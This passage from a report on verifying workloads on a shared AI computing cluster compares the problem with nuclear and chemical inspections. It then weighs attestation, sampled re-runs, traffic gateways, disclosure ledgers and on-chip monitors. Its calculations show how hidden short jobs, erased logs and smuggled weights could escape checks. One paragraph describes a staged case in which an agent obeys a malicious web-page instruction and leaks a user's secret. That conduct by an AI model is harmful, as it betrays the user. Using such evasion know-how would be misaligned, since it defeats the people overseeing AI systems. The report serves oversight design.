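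According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project concluded in February 1983 that this combination met the IAEA's aims and minimised the risk of revealing sensitive information. The project wanted all the technology holders to accept the same terms. This made the compromise easier to accept, since no company had to open its halls to inspectors unless its competitors did too.

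The arrangement suited the plants of its time, but by 1990 specialists were asking whether it would suit much larger ones, which could enrich more uranium and would hold more secrets. It also covered only plants that a country had declared.

### What carries over to a cluster

Inspectors in chemical and enrichment plants could look for evidence that was separate from the plants' secrets. A banned chemical is the same substance whichever process made it, and uranium enriched to 90% gives off the same radiation whichever centrifuge was used. On a cluster, the two are often hard to separate, because the best evidence of a bias in A's assistant may be the data or weights that A wants to protect. Inspectors face a similar problem with a drug company's microbe, which may be both the evidence and the secret.

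People who favour technical checks reply that computing is physical too. A job occupies chips for a certain time, the chips draw power, and a large training run sends huge amounts of data between them. An outsider could measure all this without reading any code. This argument works for questions of quantity, and each of the methods above has some equivalent on a cluster.

| Evidence in a plant | Nearest equivalent on a cluster | Where the equivalent falls short |
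|---|---|---|
| A balance of chemicals bought, used and sold | A register of chip-hours | A dangerous job may need very few |
| A sample that tests for listed chemicals | A test for listed abilities, such as hacking | A harmless model may have the same abilities |
| Radiation measured through a pipe | Power use and network traffic | They reveal little about a job's purpose |
| Pipes between cascades | Cables between groups of chips | Software can regroup chips without moving a cable |
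| Particles left on surfaces | Logs and saved copies of a model | The owner may be able to erase them |

#### Evidence that can disappear

Physical evidence is hard to remove completely. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, and the inspectors saw pieces there that may have come from them. If B deletes a model properly, inspectors may find no trace of it.

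Warning time matters much more on a cluster than in an enrichment plant. An operator who has rearranged a centrifuge cascade to make bomb material cannot easily put it back in two hours, whereas B can stop a job in seconds. In a challenge inspection, the host can keep inspectors waiting for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which would give B time to remove the evidence. The partners would need a continuous record of what runs on the chips, and B must not be able to tamper with it.

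Suppose there is no warning, and inspectors look at the whole cluster ten times a year at random moments. If B runs an undeclared job for 60 days, the chance that at least one visit falls within them is

1 − (305 / 365)¹⁰ ≈ 83%.

The browser attack described earlier used about 400 chip-hours. On 1,000 chips it would take 24 minutes, and a visit would have about a 0.05% chance of coinciding with it. Brief visits are a reasonable way to catch large hidden jobs, but they would almost never catch small ones.

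Model weights are also easier to smuggle out than chemicals. During a challenge inspection, inspectors can log the vehicles that leave a site and look inside some of them, but they may not search people or private passenger cars. It is difficult to remove tonnes of a chemical on foot or in private cars. By C's higher estimate, A's assistant has 930 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.9 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

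#### Managed access to B's training job

Some of the procedure transfers easily to a shared AI cluster. Suppose the oversight body wants to check that B's 30,000-chip job is training a general language model, as B declared. B covers the part of its code that contains the new training method, so it has to offer other evidence. It lets inspectors pick 1,000 documents at random from the training data and question a half-trained copy of the model. If 5% of the documents were instructions for attacking software, the sample would contain about 50 of them, but it would almost certainly miss ten hidden among billions.

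Inspectors who still had doubts could record an uncertainty. The partners would have to decide on a consequence, such as a fuller inspection by a smaller team or a pause in the job, because otherwise B could cover whatever it liked.

Choosing inspectors would be harder for three partners than for the OPCW, which can draw on a much larger membership. In an OPCW challenge inspection, no one from the accusing or accused country may join the team. If C accused A, B would be the only partner able to supply inspectors, and it might have its own reasons to favour one side. The partners would therefore need inspectors from outside.

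OPCW's clean record on company secrets is also limited evidence of how well inspectors would protect secrets at a cluster. An inspection of a low-risk chemical plant lasts at most 24 hours, not counting the time to write the report, and many years may pass before the next. Inspectors at a cluster would be there all year and would keep seeing new methods. However, many AI secrets seem to lose most of their value within months, while a chemical process can stay valuable for decades. An inspector's promise to stay silent for five years after leaving would therefore outlast nearly all of those AI secrets, provided that the inspector keeps it.

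## What technical checks can and cannot show

Technical checks reduce the number of people who have to see secrets such as B's training recipe, because a machine can erase what it has read and a human inspector cannot.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Overseers have to confirm that each declared job was what its owner said, and that nothing else ran. Many methods work for only one of these. The paper is about rival states, which might also hide entire data centres from each other. A, B and C can ignore that problem while they oversee one machine in a known building. But they would rely on the same technologies, and Baker and colleagues warn that many of these have not yet been built or stress-tested.

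### Confidential computing and attestation

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory. If partner A hosts the cluster, its staff could copy partner B's model weights while B's job is running. Confidential computing prevents this by running the job in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the operator can switch off but cannot read.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave also shows outsiders what it is running:

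1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From these the chip derives a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the signature of a genuine chip.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key for the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the chip calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the software.
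4. The chip signs the hashes. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. B compares the hashes with those of software it has approved. Only if they match does B send its code and weights, over an encrypted connection.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for an attestation. Its signature must trace back to the chip maker, its hashes must match the approved list, and it must be new. To confirm that it is new, the person checking sends the chip a random number, which the chip must include in its reply.

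A hash identifies a program without revealing what the program does. If nobody outside B's team has read B's code, the oversight body learns only that the same unknown program is running today as yesterday. To learn more, an inspector has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the hash matches. After that, the chip can confirm for the whole 60 days that B is still running the version the inspector read, so one reading could replace weeks of watching.

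Bicakci studied a public agency that uses AI to help assess grant applications. An attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but not that the assessment was sound. B and C would face the same limit with A's assistant.

Everyone has to trust the chip maker. According to Trask and colleagues, an operator would need the chip maker's help to break into an enclave. They add that the lowest layers of a chip's software are closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them from source. If the chip maker is based in A's country, B and C may worry that A's government could order it to cooperate.

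#### A private test of a Google model

Trask and colleagues tried the kind of private test that Scher and Thiergart had described. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, wanted to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, using prompts that no model had ever processed.

Google sent its model weights and AVERI sent its prompts to an enclave on one H100 chip in Google's cloud. The software ran code only after both organizations had approved it, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. If one side wanted to hide part of its code, the system could in principle confirm that the hidden part used only approved functions, none of which can send data out. A similar pilot in 2024 used GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, and five rows of a biology dataset.

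The test fell short of the design, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. Google's software contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service signed and checked the attestation. Those terms may be acceptable between a company and an evaluator who want to work together, but C would have good reason to refuse them from A.

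Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review rather than computing. Partners in a cluster could avoid some of that work by agreeing on standard terms in their founding contract.

#### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with and without confidential computing on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

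| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving a large model on four chips, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight chips, well configured | about 3% |
| Serving a model on one chip with unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Encrypting the data that the chips constantly exchange slows training, while the arithmetic itself hardly slows down. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in reporting low figures, but the training figure is not especially low.

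In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that with confidential computing on newer B300 chips, arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but serving users was 13–27% slower. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of their tests. They also cut the time needed to load a large model from 287 seconds to about 8. So a partner that tried confidential computing with ordinary software might reject it because of slowdowns it could mostly avoid.

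If the training figure held for the whole cluster, B's 60-day job on 30,000 chips would take 66 to 68 days. The extra 4.3 to 5.6 million chip-hours would cost $10.8–14 million, about half of the $27 million that B saved by using the shared cluster. If a leak would lose B a lead worth $200 million, B should pay this only if confidential computing lowers the chance of a leak by at least 5.4 to 7 percentage points.

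The real slowdown would probably be greater, because B's job would spread over 3,750 servers of this size. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, chips in different servers cannot exchange data directly in confidential mode. The data must pass through each server's main processor, and neither study measured how much this slows a job.

Yin and Wang describe another gap. Attestation does not cover the software that connects the chips within a server and controls where their data can go. The host runs that software, so if A hosted the cluster, B would have to trust A's staff with it. Yin and Wang got two linked chips to work with full functionality inside an enclave, and two such pairs to run side by side, isolated from each other. They could not complete their tests with all eight chips.

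Companies can already buy the basic technology. Google Cloud sells confidential machines, for example, but customers who use Gemini through its ordinary interface do not get this protection, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

### Re-running random samples

The oversight body could also check B's work by repeating some of it:

1. While B trains its model, it regularly saves a copy of the half-trained weights. It also records the data, settings and random numbers that it used between one copy and the next.
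2. B sends the oversight body a hash of each record. B cannot change a record later without changing its hash, and the hash does not reveal what the record contains.
3. The oversight body picks some segments at random.
4. B loads the records for those segments onto a trusted machine. The machine starts from one saved copy, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next copy.
5. The machine reports whether they match and erases everything else.

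*OVIG* (2026) notes that this gives more direct evidence of how B trained the model than testing the finished model does. The oversight body learns whether the sampled records are true, while A and C learn nothing about B's recipe.

A few hundred checks are enough if false declarations are common. Suppose that 1% of the segments are false. A single random check then has a 99% chance of missing them, and the chance that 300 checks find at least one is

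1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The length of the job makes almost no difference to this result, so the method suits enormous training runs. The share of false segments matters much more. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the oversight body would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it.

Repeating 300 of 10,000 segments means redoing 3% of B's job, or 1.3 million chip-hours. That would cost $3.2 million at the assumed rent and take a trusted machine with 1,000 chips 54 days. If B divided the job into 100,000 shorter segments, the same number of checks would take five and a half days, but B would have to save ten times as many copies of its model. If the model has 700 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone would fill about 140 petabytes across all the copies.

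B must trust that the machine repeating the work leaks nothing, and the oversight body must trust that B cannot influence the machine. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that all sides guard together. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order", though partners who already share a building might manage it more easily than two rival states.

Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because computers round their results, and the same sum can come out slightly differently on another type of chip or when the machine adds the numbers in another order. B would have to record which hardware and software it used, or the oversight body would have to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues outline ways to handle this, but they list tests for recognising fabricated records among the problems that still need research.

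#### Work that nobody declared

The oversight body draws its sample from B's own records, so it can test whether B's declarations are true but cannot detect work that B never declared. If B truthfully declares 34,000 chips' worth of work and uses another 1,000 chips for an undeclared job, all 300 samples will match, and a sample of three million would match too.

Sampling does make the register of chip-hours more useful, because repeating a segment on the trusted machine also shows how much computing the segment needs. If B declares 43.2 million chip-hours and the samples suggest that the job needs 40 million, inspectors can ask about the other 3.2 million. They still need an independent count of the chips and an independent record of how long each one was busy.

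### Recording all traffic in and out

Hidden work is of little use to B if the results never leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

The gateway hashes all the data that pass through it in either direction. It sends only the hashes to the oversight body, and both sides note the time. The partner that sent or received the data must keep the originals. Later, the oversight body picks some of the hashes and asks for the matching data. A guarded verification centre checks whether a declared job produced those data, for example by rerunning the job, and nobody on the oversight body's staff sees the data directly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records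 if 0.1% of the records were false.

Unusually, the two sides never have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter, a simple component with no electronics, copies the light in one fibre into another. B can use one to see everything the gateway sends to the oversight body and confirm that it is only hashes. The oversight body can watch B's equipment in the same way. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. This design would appeal to partners who distrust the chip maker or one another's chip factories.

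So far it is only a design, which Cankaya and colleagues have simulated in software at about 39 megabits a second. A single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. They argue that the parts already exist, because other engineers have built devices that do similar filtering at full speed. A first version could connect one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. They expect a small team to need a few months to build it, and the programmable chips, network cards and optical parts to cost less than the team's salaries. They believe the approach would scale to more than 100,000 chips, the size of the example cluster.

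Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway would not stop undeclared work from running inside the cluster. It also depends on guards to ensure that the cluster has no other outside connection. Some information could still leak through the gateway, and checking the recorded data requires the same exact repetition that makes sampling difficult. Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in computer and physical security to attack the design before anyone relies on it. They are also working on similar devices for the network inside a cluster.

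A gateway could still help with attacks like the one on Firefox, which use too few chip-hours to stand out in a register. An attack launched from the cluster has to leave through a cable. If a victim reported one, the oversight body could ask for the data behind the hashes from that time, and a partner that could not produce it would have to explain why.

This would be a heavy burden for B's chatbot, because B would have to keep everything its customers type and every answer the chatbot gives. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip sends out up to 2,000 words or parts of words a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each word or part. At that rate, B's 12,000 chips would send out about 0.4 petabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues think storing this would cost little compared with a data centre. Customers' objections might be a bigger problem than the cost, even if inspectors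 opened the records only when they had a specific reason.

### Disclosure rules inside a confidential system

Confidential computing stops outsiders from looking into B's enclave, so they also cannot see what an AI agent inside it sends to other companies. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., November 2026) describes CORDE, a system that keeps a user's data inside the enclave unless the software first records what it is about to send.

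Before the agent searches the web, for example, the software writes the exact query, the recipient and the reason to a ledger in a separate enclave, and sends the query only after the ledger confirms the entry. The user can read the entries later. The ledger numbers them and signs the latest number, so the user would notice if one were missing.

Shiina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, on one H100 in Microsoft's cloud and ran the ledger on three small machines. They gave the agent 723 tasks from AppWorld, a set of tests with imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify, and compared the results with those from the same setup without a ledger.

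| | Without the ledger | With the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds (+0.44%) |
| Tasks completed | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |
| Outside requests per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |

Each ledger entry took about 43 milliseconds. The ledger could handle about 880 entries a second, roughly enough for 7,300 such tasks at once. All 13,402 requests that reached the imitation services matched an entry. The agent failed most of its tasks, but it behaved identically without the ledger, so the ledger did not cause the failures. The delay was small partly because the model was slow, and it would matter more for a fast program that sent thousands of short messages.

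Shiina and colleagues also staged an incident with invented data. An agent followed a malicious instruction on a web page and sent out a user's secret. The ledger had recorded the request, so the user could see what had happened. A different AI agent then investigated inside the enclave and told the provider the cause without revealing the secret. Inspectors could use this as a form of managed access to find out how a customer had misused B's chatbot without reading the customer's conversations.

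Users have to trust the chip maker and whoever reviewed the software. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the service provider will avoid any trick that users could later discover in the records, because it would lose their trust. That assumption is reasonable for a company with many customers but weaker for a partner with a strong motive to deceive.

On a cluster, the oversight body could read the ledger in place of the users, and A and C would see only its conclusions. But CORDE follows one user's data at a time and does not cover data combined from many users. Training needs combined data, so CORDE fits B's chatbot better than B's training job. OpenAI and Anthropic are also working on confidential services, according to Shiina and colleagues. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) surveyed the field and judged several of the hardware components mature enough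 for targeted use, but found no widely established framework that joins the components into a complete system for AI agents.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. B would publish a hash of its weights, run its model on a test question, and hand over the answer and a proof. Anyone could then confirm that the model with that hash gave that answer, without seeing the weights or having to trust B, the operator or the chip maker.

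Bicakci judged in April 2026 that producing such proofs still took a prohibitive amount of computing for models with tens of billions of weights, and A's assistant may have several hundred billion. *OVIG* reaches a similar conclusion about routine training of large models. Other cryptographic methods let a machine calculate with encrypted data that it cannot read. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at 100 to 10,000 times, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours.

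Proofs about short calculations take much less computation, and some cryptocurrencies use them to check payments. B could commit to the chip-hours of each of its jobs and prove that the total stays within its share, without showing A and C the individual jobs. The proof would establish that B had added the numbers correctly, but the accuracy of those numbers would depend on whoever counted the chip-hours.

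### Chips with guarantees built in

Some engineers want to build that count into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a "guarantee processor" that sits beside each AI chip in a sealed case and monitors what goes in and out. It could count the chip's operations, save samples of its memory to compare with a declaration, or block it from working with chips outside an approved group. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself.

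This would answer questions about quantity directly, and the partners would not have to rely on the operator's word. They would have to trust the processor's design and the factory instead. Aarne and Petrie favour open designs that experts from every country can examine. They also suggest taking one finished device in 1,000 apart to look for flaws. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

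1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For the example cluster, that would mean sacrificing about 100 devices. Buyers would also receive devices at random, so nobody could arrange to get a particular batch.

A processor that can stop a chip gives a lot of power to whoever sets its rules. If A set them, it could shut down B's chatbot during a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. C, which has the smallest share, would benefit most from this requirement.

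Guarantee processors are a long way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed to check compliance with a treaty were the least mature. It cites an estimate that secure on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Partners who need the counters in only one cluster could skip much of those last four years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful about one version, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

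Scher and Thiergart also describe a simpler measure that needs only small changes to existing equipment. The partners could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the huge amounts of data that a large training run exchanges. B's 12,000 chatbot chips would form 94 such groups. Without reading any of B's code, inspectors could then be fairly confident that B was not using the chips together to train a large model. But B could no longer use those chips for training at night, when few customers are awake.

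Power meters and other instruments outside the chips are a useful supplement, but on their own they only weakly limit hidden computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found this for power.

### What works at the scale of a cluster

Ordinary record-keeping is the only technical check that already works at this scale. Cloud companies keep records of chips and hours to bill their customers, and Ansari classes this as ready to use. All more ambitious checks have been run on only a handful of chips or not at all.

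| Method | Largest demonstration described here | What a 100,000-chip cluster would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's records of chips and hours | Commercial clouds | Someone to check the operator |
| Confidential computing | Training on eight chips in one server | Tests across thousands of servers |
| Private test of a secret model | One chip | A version for models that need many chips |
| Re-running samples | Research on models far below the frontier | A trusted machine and reliable repetition |
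| Recording traffic | A slow software simulation | A working gateway and guards |
| Enforced disclosure | One AI chip and a three-machine ledger | A version that covers training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Small neural networks | Far cheaper proofs |
| Guarantee processors | Design only | Prototypes, then production |

Scaling from eight chips to 100,000 takes more than extra equipment, because the thousands of servers in a large job constantly exchange data. Confidential computing slows that exchange, and attestation does not yet fully cover it. The partners could start by testing both methods on a small part of the cluster. Running 1,000 chips in confidential mode for a month would give them a better estimate of the slowdown than any of the published figures.

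### Which checks answer which question

If the methods matured, A, B and C could combine them so that each covers a weakness of another.

| Question | Combination | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who is running which workload? | Each partner signs its jobs, and the chips attest to what they run | Whether the chip maker and the host deserve trust |
| On how many chips, and for how long? | The operator's register, with re-run samples to test the declared hours | Small discrepancies |
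| For what purpose? | Private tests of the model, attestation that the tested version is in use, and inspectors | Intentions, and faults that nobody tested for |
| Is anything running that nobody has declared? | A count of all chips, attestation from every chip in use, recorded traffic and unannounced visits | Small jobs |

Detecting undeclared work, such as B's hidden 1,000-chip job, requires several checks at once. The operator knows the building holds 100,000 chips, and visiting inspectors can confirm the number. If every chip had to attest to an approved program before starting work, 1,000 busy chips without an attestation would stand out. The gateway would also record anything the job sent outside. Today the partners would have only the operator's register and the visits, which would almost always miss a short job.

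The sceptics' argument looks weakest on the questions of who and how much, since the partners need no new science to begin answering them.

No combination of these checks can establish a job's purpose. Suppose that the oversight body privately tests A's assistant and finds that it recommends firms from all three countries equally often. Attestation confirms that the ministries use the version tested, and re-run samples confirm that A trained it on the declared data. B and C would then know a great deal about the assistant, but not whether A had chosen the data to influence its advice on a subject the tests left out.

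Baker and colleagues make the same distinction. A technical check can confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit on an agreed test, but not that the test and the limit address the real danger. Testing a model that finds weaknesses in software also cannot reveal what B intends to do with them.
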